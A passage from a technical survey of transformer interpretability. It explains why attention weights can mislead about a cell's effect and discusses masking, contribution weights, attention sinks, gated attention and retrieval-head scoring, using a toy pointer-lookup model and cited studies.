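Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a cell pushed the output towards a result or away from it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares several explanations of one prediction by a sentiment classifier. All of them mark the word "questionable" as important, but only two, which can produce negative scores, show that it pushed the classifier towards a negative verdict. Average and maximum attention both rank "popular" highest, unlike every other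 method.

### Why gradients fade when attention is sharp

Let r_j be the weighted average of the projected value vectors at all the other positions. Since o = α_ij u_j + (1 − α_ij) r_j, the key path can be rewritten as

α_ij (1 − α_ij) · Δs · (u_j − r_j)

The output's sensitivity to small changes in a cell's key vanishes when the cell's attention weight is 0 or 1. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one cell still responds to small changes in that cell's content, but hardly at all to small changes in its key.

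The gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a large change. Doubling the scale of the query in the four-cell model raises the addressed cell's weight to 0.9993. Reversing the signs of both entries in that cell's address code then lowers its score from 8 to −8 and the total from about +1 to about −1, whereas the gradient predicts that the total will drop by only 0.02.

*Echo* (2026) proves the matching result for queries: as attention concentrates, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query goes to zero. In pointer tasks, the address reaches the head through the query. When a lookup puts all its attention on one cell, a gradient method would therefore assign the address almost no importance, even though changing the address changes which cell the model reads.

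*AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives among keys and queries in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching quickly. To address them, it recomputes the softmax with the changed key or query and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

### What happens when a cell is masked

Instead of nudging a cell, an experimenter can mask it, which means setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes zero, and every other weight α_in grows to α_in / (1 − α_ij) so that the weights again sum to 1. The head's new output is (o − α_ij u_j) / (1 − α_ij). Subtracting the old output leaves

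Δo = α_ij / (1 − α_ij) · (o − u_j)

Language models keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and deleting some of them saves memory. Engineers have derived this formula several times to work out how much each deletion changes the output. *CAOTE* (2025) gives an example in which including the values in the calculation changes which token is best to delete. *PeekKV* (2026) proves that the formula is exact for a single token, and *DropKV* (2026) extends it to sets of tokens. The formula is exact only for the head's output, not for the model's final answer.

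The factor α/(1 − α) is 1 at a weight of 0.5 and 19 at a weight of 0.95, which makes masking a strongly attended cell look drastic. But at a high weight, o is already close to u_j. In terms of the other positions, the same change is

Δo = α_ij (r_j − u_j)

A cell's effect on the output depends on how far its value differs from what the other cells would supply without it. If the two are equal, masking the cell doesn't change the output, whatever the cell's attention weight.

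Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe attention self-repair, in which masking one attended position doesn't change the output because its weight shifts to another position with the same value. In their example, three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two leaves the output at 1, and masking both brings it to 0. The gradient with respect to either position's attention score also misses this effect. It is zero because the position's value, u_j, equals the output, o. They report that self-repair occurred in every language model they tested.

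Masking can be badly misleading in the pointer task. Suppose all four cells store 1 and the address is 10, as before. Cell 10 has a weight of 0.964, but masking it leaves the total at exactly 1. Flipping its bit changes the total to −0.93 and changes the answer.

When the four-cell model is given random memories, flipping the addressed bit always changes its answer, but masking the addressed cell changes it only half the time. With that cell masked, the head reads mostly from the two cells whose addresses differ from its address by one bit, and the result matches the missing bit by chance in half of all memories. An unchanged answer after masking is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the cell. Chance agreement would be much rarer if the cells stored words.

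### Different weights, same output

The formulas above take the weights as given, but other weights might have produced the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens. A head computes a weighted sum of n projected value vectors, one for each position. These span at most d_v dimensions, where d_v is the length of the head's value vectors. If n is larger than d_v, the vectors are linearly dependent, so one can change the weights without changing the sum. The weights must also still add up to one, which adds a constraint, so such a change is guaranteed to exist when n exceeds d_v + 1. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive, so infinitely many attention patterns then give exactly the same output on that input.

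In the four-cell model, the head writes a single number for each cell. When the memory is 0, 1, 1, 0, cells 10 and 01 both store 1, so swapping their attention weights leaves the total at 0.93. The answer is still right, even though the new map weights the wrong cell heavily.

Brunner and colleagues note that concentrated attention leaves less freedom to change the weights without changing the output, because a weight near zero can decrease only slightly. If one position has all the weight, different weights can give the same output only when that position's projected value vector equals some weighted average of the others.

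The argument also applies to only one input at a time. This matters for lookups because the swapped map gives the wrong output when cell 01 stores 0. If the weights depend on the address but not on the stored bits, flipping the bit in cell j changes the total by 2α_ij. The outputs on different memories therefore determine every weight, even when the output on one memory does not.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that Brunner and colleagues allow any weights that sum to 1, whereas a real head must compute its weights from queries and keys of limited size. A head may therefore be unable to produce many of the alternative weights, although more than one set can still give the same output.

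Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. They tested it on BERT, a language model whose heads have 64 value dimensions. Effective and ordinary attention were the same on sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, but on longer ones their correlation fell with length. Ordinary attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the separator tokens between passages, and this peak disappeared in effective attention. The value vectors of these tokens also tend to be short, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that remains a probability distribution.

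### The dispute of 2019

In February 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* started a dispute over much of this. In their main models, which were not transformers, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions) turned the words into vectors, and a single attention layer averaged them. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

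For the first test, they compared the weights with two measures. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention held fixed so that only the value path contributes. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in output after deleting that word. The table gives the average agreement between the word rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ranges cover the two classes of a dataset.

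| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The bAbI task is the closest of these to a pointer lookup because the model must find the one sentence in a short story that answers a question. The LSTM answered every test question correctly, but its attention weights correlated only weakly with either measure.

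Some of this disagreement may be noise. Kendall's τ counts the order of irrelevant words as much as that of important ones, so two rankings can share their top word and still score low. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that on most datasets gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than with attention, despite the same noise.

The last column of the table comes from models that process each word separately before attention. We would expect the better agreement there from the value path, because in these models the gradient for a word contains that word's own weight as a factor. After an LSTM, changing one word changes the vectors at many positions, so the weight at the word's own position reflects only part of that word's effect.

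For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model but replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. They also searched, for each input, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same, and frequently came close to the largest possible difference. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights were highest on "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, the prediction usually depended on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

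Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by their effect on the model's decision. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which is equivalent to masking those inputs. Their main models classified documents by attending to sentences, usually ten or fewer. Across the four datasets, in 8% to 12% of documents, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it.

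The masking formula makes this result less surprising. Several sentences of a sports question are about sport, so when one is masked, the others supply much the same value. Serrano and Smith give the same explanation, though they still found the result surprising for so few sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. Ranking the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

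Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were learned together with the rest of the network, so choosing weights freely for each input does not show that any model would produce them. They added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

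They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they made attention uniform, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets because a task that a model can do without attention can't show whether attention explains anything.

Next, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combines the outputs using fixed weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

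| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter got the adversarial weights from complete models that they trained to match the original predictions with different attention. On IMDB, one such model kept an F1 score of 0.906 while its attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the attention in these models could not move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's had without affecting the predictions, and it was a much worse guide for the simple network on every task except anemia.

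The reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", shows that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, because another model can use them to find informative words. It also shows that searching for new weights separately for each input exaggerates how freely attention can vary. But it does not show that a heavily weighted word caused the original model's prediction. An informative word can receive a high weight and still not affect the prediction if other words supply the same information. Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the only faithful account of a model's decision.

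Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit the reply with the argument that causal intervention is necessary. This overstates the reply's case, since its experiments mostly involve retraining models rather than intervening in them, but researchers did increasingly ablate heads in the following years.

### Two cases from 2026

Recent work on transformers has found similar mismatches. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve's rank, a measure of how many rational points it has, is 0 or 1. The input was a sequence of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces, in which those at prime positions determine the rest. The models were about 99% accurate. Some of their neurons closely reproduce the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known heuristic that adds up the traces at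 the primes p with weights proportional to log(p)/p.

Konda patched the residual stream between curves of different rank, one position at a time, and measured how much of the output difference each patch restored, averaged over 200 pairs. For some of these positions, the table compares this effect with the attention they receive from one head in the first layer.

| Position | Share of the difference restored | Attention weight |
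|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect on the output but receives almost no attention. The position that receives the most attention, 11, is not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention is informative at a coarser level, since nearly all first-layer heads favour primes.

The mismatch is less clear than it looks. The attention column covers only one of four heads in that layer, and position 31 may act through another. Konda also doesn't say whether the patch comes before or after the first layer, and if it comes after, the relevant attention is in the second layer. The patching results are a little odd too, because position 11 matters several times less than position 31. Traces typically grow as the square root of p, so position 11 should matter slightly more in the Mestre-Nagao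 sum. The effects are small and have no error bars, so some of the ranking could be noise.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, provide a simpler comparison using TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled example rows. In each layer, three heads attend between the columns of a row. Gupta and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's attention was with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one position gets all the attention and 1 when every position gets the same amount.

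On a task with the target a·b + c, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had an attention entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 in that layer shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times the largest effect of any other head in any layer, while ablating head 0 did almost nothing. On a second task with 50 input columns, the two heads were again about equally concentrated in the first layer, and again only head 2 mattered there.

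Entropy measures how concentrated attention is but not where it goes, so the two heads may well attend to different columns. The result still rules out identifying the heads that matter by concentration alone. Gupta and colleagues also call selective attention necessary, though not sufficient, for a head to matter, but their data don't support the claim that it is necessary. Head 1 had an entropy above 0.6 at all five layers they sampled, yet on the 50-column task its largest ablation effect was 0.035 standard deviations, compared with 0.023 for head 0.

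## How the value and output projections change what an attended cell contributes

Two heads with equally concentrated attention, like the pair in TabPFN-2.5, can affect the output very differently if their OV circuits write different vectors. A cell's contribution to a head's output depends on its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector, and how closely that vector aligns with the head's total output.

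### Counting length and direction

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced a norm-based analysis that replaces the attention weight α with α‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the norm, or length, of the projected value vector u. They applied it to BERT on 992 text samples from Wikipedia. For ordinary tokens, weight and vector length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Separator tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors, with a correlation of −0.69. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the attention on separators hardly affects BERT's predictions. Vector length also reduces the contribution of common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while attention weight had almost no relation to frequency.

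Length alone still misses cancellation, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions add up to very little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore also count direction. For a head with output o, the contribution weight of cell j at position i is

c_ij = ⟨o, α_ij u_j⟩ / ‖o‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. Since the vectors α_ij u_j add up to o, their dot products with o add up to ⟨o, o⟩, which is ‖o‖², and so the contribution weights always sum to 1. Writing the dot product in terms of an angle separates the three factors:

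c_ij = α_ij · (‖u_j‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, u_j)

The cosine is 1 for a cell whose vector points the same way as the output, 0 for a perpendicular one and −1 for an opposite one. A cell with a negative cosine has a negative contribution weight, so the other cells' weights sum to more than 1. In the hand-built four-cell model, with memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, the addressed cell has a contribution weight of 1.04. Cells 00 and 11, which store the opposite bit, have −0.02 each.

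A second version of the measure replaces o with the output of the whole attention layer. Its weights sum to 1 over all heads and cells together, which allows comparisons between heads, including heads that partly cancel each other.

### Weight, share and effect

Suppose a head attends to two cells with the following weights and vectors.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
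| Projected value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Vector added to the output | (0.08, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| Share by length | 12% | 88% |
| Contribution weight | 0.017 | 0.983 |

The output is (0.08, 0.6). Cell A gets four fifths of the attention, but B supplies about 98% of the output. (The share by length is only 88%, because the contribution weights of perpendicular vectors are proportional to their squared lengths.)

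If later layers read only the first coordinate and answer 1 when it is positive, cell A alone determines the answer. Reversing A's vector changes the output to (−0.08, 0.6) and flips the answer, while changing B's second coordinate has no effect. In this case the attention map would point to the right cell, but the contribution weights would point to the wrong one. This is plausible because the components of a transformer read the residual stream through matrices that ignore many directions. A head's output may serve several later components, and the largest part of it may be irrelevant to the answer. One remedy is to score a head by how far it moves the model towards the answer token.

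Contribution weights also depend on the choice of origin for the projected value vectors. Adding the vector (10, 0) to every projected value vector shifts the head's output by exactly (10, 0), because the attention weights sum to 1. A constant in a later layer can subtract this shift, so that the model computes the same function as before. Yet the contribution weights of A and B change from 0.017 and 0.983 to 0.80 and 0.20, almost the same as the attention weights. A large component that all the projected values share makes contribution weights resemble attention weights, whether or not it carries any information.

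Masking does not have this problem, because its effect depends only on the differences between value vectors. But it measures how much the output changes when a cell is removed, which can differ from how much the cell contributes. In the earlier example where all four cells store 1, masking the addressed cell changes nothing, although its contribution weight is 0.96.

### Tests on language models

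Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. In every head and layer, they scored each token by its average contribution to later positions. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted the text, and repeated the test with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, predictions should get much worse without the highest-scoring tokens' vectors and only slightly worse without the lowest-scoring ones.

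On maths problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate. Plain attention weights did worst, and α‖u‖ fell in between. Accounting for direction gave the largest single improvement. The ranking was much the same on web text.

These comparisons leave out attention sinks, positions such as the first token that receive much attention in many heads whatever their content. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the most attended tokens made the models collapse at once, while deleting the tokens with the highest contribution weights degraded them more gradually. A model that collapses without a token evidently needed it, so by the rule of the researchers' own test, the collapse is a sign that attention correctly ranks sinks as critical. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead take it as a sign that this ranking is wrong. Contribution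 weights seem to be better than attention at identifying which content matters, but not at identifying everything the model depends on. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, lost performance early even when the researchers removed the tokens that most measures ranked lowest, because these included sinks.

They also measured how much of the variance in contribution weights each factor explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives this share, R², for products of the factors. Relative length is ‖u‖/‖o‖, and alignment is the cosine.

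| Predictor | All tokens | First token only | All but the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention alone explains about 5% of the variance across all tokens and 45% when the first token is excluded, so the first token accounts for much of the mismatch. For the remaining tokens, adding alignment raises the explained variance to 83%, and adding length helps much less.

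The R² of 0.055 measures how well attention predicts a cell's contribution weight, not how well it predicts the model's behaviour. The product of all three factors is the contribution weight by definition, so its R² would be 1 in any model, even if the contributions had little to do with the answer. The output is also a sum that includes the cell's own vector, so a cell that dominates the sum automatically aligns with it. This gives alignment a built-in advantage as a predictor.

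### Can values select the addressed cell?

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* cites value projections as one reason its pointer model's attention barely concentrates on the addressed cell. Whether they can be a reason depends on the input order. In the pointer task, the memory comes before the address. If the model has a causal mask, the memory cells cannot attend to later positions, so no information about the address reaches them in any layer. Their projected value vectors are then the same for every address, so a head's value projection may favour some cells over others, but it will favour the same cells for every address.

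When only the address changes, what a head retrieves from memory can therefore change only through its attention weights. Unless the model selects the cell after attention, even a lookup that uses little attention weight must shift some weight from one cell to another. This makes comparing maps for different addresses more informative than looking for a high weight in one map.

If the address comes first, or there is no causal mask, the value vectors alone can determine which cell contributes. Layer 1 copies the address to every memory cell. An MLP at each cell compares the address with the cell's own code and keeps the stored bit only if the two match. With memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, cell 10 then holds +1 and the other three hold 0. A head in layer 2 can attend equally to all six positions and write 1/6, which has the correct sign, into the answer coordinate. Its attention map is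 flat for every address, but its contribution weights reveal the lookup because they are 1 for the addressed cell and 0 for every other position.

A causal model's attention map can obscure a sharp lookup when most of the attention goes to a position that contributes nothing. In the hand-built model, position 5 holds an address bit but no memory bit, so the OV circuit writes nothing from it into the answer coordinate. If its score in the layer 2 head rises from negligible to 6, it takes 88% of the attention, and the weight on the addressed cell drops from 0.96 to 0.12. The total in the answer coordinate shrinks from 0.93 to 0.11 but keeps its sign, and the contribution weights stay the same. Dividing the addressed cell's weight by the total weight on the four memory cells gives 0.96 again. In this design, the rule that the addressed cell needs more than half of the attention therefore applies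 only to the attention on positions that contribute something.

### Why heads need a sink

Position 5 in this example is an attention sink. Trained language models usually have one at the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of models such as LLaMA. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average and has an average contribution weight of 0.14. (They list identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.) A sink also makes attention look more selective than it is. In the same model, the average entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more diffuse, is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

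The usual explanation for why heads attend to the first token is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no position holds useful information. The first token is a convenient target because every later position can attend to it. If the first token's projected value vector is close to zero, attending to it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that one task requires an attention sink. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a marked trigger position and zero everywhere else. Any single softmax attention layer that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. If it gave noticeable weight to other tokens there, the OV circuit would have to shrink their vectors to almost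 nothing to keep the output near zero. But the same matrices apply at the trigger position, where the output depends on those tokens. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. Attention that replaces softmax with ReLU can solve the task without a sink because its weights can all be zero.

Ran-Milo cites a real example of this behavior, a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. In a pointer model, a head would need an attention sink if it handled only some addresses and had to contribute almost nothing for the rest.

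Training experiments also suggest that normalisation causes attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with sigmoid attention in models with a billion parameters. Without normalisation, the models had no sink and predicted text about as well as with softmax. The sink returned when the weights had to sum to 1 again.

Models draw attention to the first token in different ways. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace one route in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers treat it in a fixed way, and an early MLP then writes enormous values into a few of its coordinates. After normalisation, these values dominate the vector. The first token therefore has nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key, in every prompt, and heads can learn queries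 that match it. But sinks can form without such enormous values. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation step, the values shrank from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a strong sink hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) links that model's sink to a learned query bias, the first MLP's treatment of the position vector, and the key matrix. Other models have sinks without one or another of these, so no single mechanism explains them all.

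Sun and colleagues found two stronger influences. Heads with 8 dimensions rarely formed sinks (4.1%), probably because they have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others. When the training loss covered only positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share fell from 46.0% to 13.0% with no loss in prediction quality. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

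### Are sinks passive?

On the passive view, a sink stores spare attention and adds almost nothing to the output. The lengths of sinks' value vectors fit this view well. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as the median one in the same head. Models that process both images and text show a similar pattern. In several of the models that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines, sinks inside the image receive 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contribute only 3% to 16% of the output's length.

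Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that attention sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative cosines, between −0.1 and −0.2, in all five of their models. When a head spreads small weights over many tokens, its output accumulates a component in the direction their value vectors share, and a sink whose value vector points the other way cancels some of it.

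If so, a head's output should be shortest when the sink has most of the attention but not all of it, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone observe this. An example with round numbers reproduces the effect. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other, so that the average of many has a length of about 0.45, and the sink's value vector has length 0.2. The table shows the length of the head's output when the sink's vector opposes the others, with a cosine of −0.2, and when it is perpendicular to them.

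| Attention on the sink | Output length, opposed | Output length, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In both columns, the output is shortest before the sink has all the attention. Opposition makes this dip in length deeper, but a dip alone does not prove that the sink opposes anything.

Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily worsened the model's predictions. This is evidence against a strictly passive sink, whose removal would do no harm, but it doesn't single out suppression as the explanation. Later layers may simply have learned to rely on a constant vector from the sink, and would work less well without it whatever its direction. Rotating the vector without changing its length would help to separate the two explanations. Without the sink's vector, the outputs of quiet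 heads also fell within the narrow range of directions that ordinary tokens share, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this, because what remains is an average of ordinary tokens.

Results from image models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the constant matters. The paper describes two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these to zero changed little. Others have value vectors of ordinary length and add the same vector to many positions at once. Setting those to zero changed the model's later representations substantially, but replacing them with the sink's vector from a different image had a much smaller effect. Most of such a sink's contribution is therefore the same for every image, so the sink can have a large contribution weight and a real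 causal influence while carrying almost no information about the input.

### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to contribute little, a direct way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, 2025) tested this by multiplying each head's weighted average by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the attending position. In a model with 15 billion parameters, average attention on the first token depended strongly on the kind of gate.

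| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head and coordinate | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, computed at the attended position | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the attending position, and the gate can close almost completely. A head needs these properties to switch itself off for some queries and not others, so the pattern supports the usual explanation better than the headline figure does. Sun and colleagues got the same result in their own models, where per-head gates that depended on the current residual stream cut the share of heads with a strong sink from 46.0% to 6.4%, while fixed gates left it above 40%.

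Attention maps are still unreliable in gated models. A gated head can put 0.9 of its attention on a cell and then multiply the result by 0.05, but the map shows only the 0.9. The average gate value was 0.116 in the version with the lowest first-token attention, so heavy damping is routine. The map now omits the effect of the gate rather than that of the sink's value vector, so any calculation of a cell's contribution has to include the gate.

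Sinks may not vanish entirely. Fesser and colleagues found that gating an image model eliminated its near-zero sinks but raised the number of the other kind from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention, even though the model gives its heads a learned sink that belongs to no token. The paper suggests looking for positions with a high weight and a short value vector, which would also be a sensible first check on a pointer model whose attention seems to miss the addressed cell. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the evidence on gating covers only contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and models smaller than many now in use.

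### Later layers and changing weights

Norm-based analysis and contribution weights both describe how much each cell contributes to the sum computed by a single attention layer. Later computation can change which contributions are largest. After attention, the vector at a position mixes information from many cells, and an MLP may amplify one cell's part and erase another's.

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended norm-based analysis through the MLP with integrated gradients, which divides a nonlinear function's output among its inputs. They compared the maps before and after each component to measure how much it reordered the contributions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order did not change. For MLPs, the average was 0.79 in BERT and 0.85 in GPT-2. Normalisation steps reordered contributions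 more, with averages of 0.73 in BERT and 0.62 in GPT-2. These changes partly cancelled out within a layer, so a map taken halfway through can exaggerate the whole layer's effect. The extended method covers only one layer at a time and does not show what the model's answer depends on.

Both measures also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss changes that act through a query or a key. In the four-cell model, position 5 and cell 11 have contribution weights close to zero in the head that fetches the bit, although changing the address information at either can flip the answer. The removal tests on language models partly share this limitation. Setting a projected value vector to zero leaves every attention weight in that layer unchanged, so the tests detect a token's influence on attention only in the layers above.

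## Heads that attend to the right place but do not carry the answer

The measures so far compare positions within one layer. But a language model can have more than a thousand heads, so anyone studying a lookup first has to find the heads that perform it. An early and influential method identified these heads using attention weights alone.

### Detecting retrieval heads by their attention

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester inserts a short passage, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asks a question that the passage answers. When the model generates a token from the needle, that token counts toward a head's retrieval score if the head's most attended position lies in the needle and holds the same token. The score is the share of the needle's tokens that count, so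 nine out of ten gives 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average of at least 0.1 a retrieval head.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. When the researchers removed the 50 highest-scoring heads, roughly 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 points. Removing random heads lowered scores much less.

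The score does not measure what a head writes. It works for literal copying because the attended token is the answer, so a head that copies that token writes the answer. In the hand-built four-cell model, with memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, the layer 2 head attends most to cell 10, which holds a 1, and the model outputs 1. The head therefore gets a perfect score.

Two changes to this head show how the score can go wrong. If the head's value matrix is zero, the head writes nothing but still scores 1 as long as another head supplies the right answer. If position 5 becomes an attention sink that takes 88% of the attention, the head scores 0, although it still writes enough from cell 10 to produce the right answer.

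The heads that the method finds still matter in practice. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their own answers to those of a copy without its retrieval heads. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a long-context benchmark from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Removing the same number of other heads from the copy instead gave 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. On Qwen3-8B, removing random heads worked slightly better than removing retrieval heads at that length (45.9 against 45.6).

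### When the answer has to be inferred

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, asks questions that share no distinctive words with the planted sentence, so the model has to connect the two by meaning. For example, the sentence places a character called Yuki next door to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks who has been to Helsinki, where the museum is.

A head that helps to answer this question may attend to "Kiasma" while the model generates "Yuki". Because the tokens differ, the retrieval score does not count this attention. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) report in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that the highest retrieval score of any head falls from 0.97 on the literal test to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

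The head can still write "Yuki" from the position of "Kiasma" because its OV circuit acts on the residual stream there, not the token itself. The museum doesn't determine who lives next door, so an earlier layer must have copied "Yuki" to that position.

### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues score a head by how far it pushes the model towards the correct answer. A model turns its final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token by taking a dot product with a vector for that token. Call the answer token's vector w, its output direction. As before, α_j is the head's attention weight on position j, and u_j is the projected value vector there. The contribution of position j to the answer's logit is then

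φ_j = α_j · ⟨w, u_j⟩

This resembles the contribution weight of the previous section, but it compares the vector with the answer's direction instead of the head's own output.

The next step compares the planted passage with the rest of the text. If the passage has m of the N available tokens, the head's score at this step is

S = Σ_(j inside) φ_j − m/(N − m) · Σ_(j outside) φ_j

The factor m/(N − m) scales the outside sum down to what it would be for a stretch of text as long as the passage. A head that favours the answer equally from every position, for example because the token is common, gets a score of zero. The final score is the average of S over all steps where the model generates a correct answer token.

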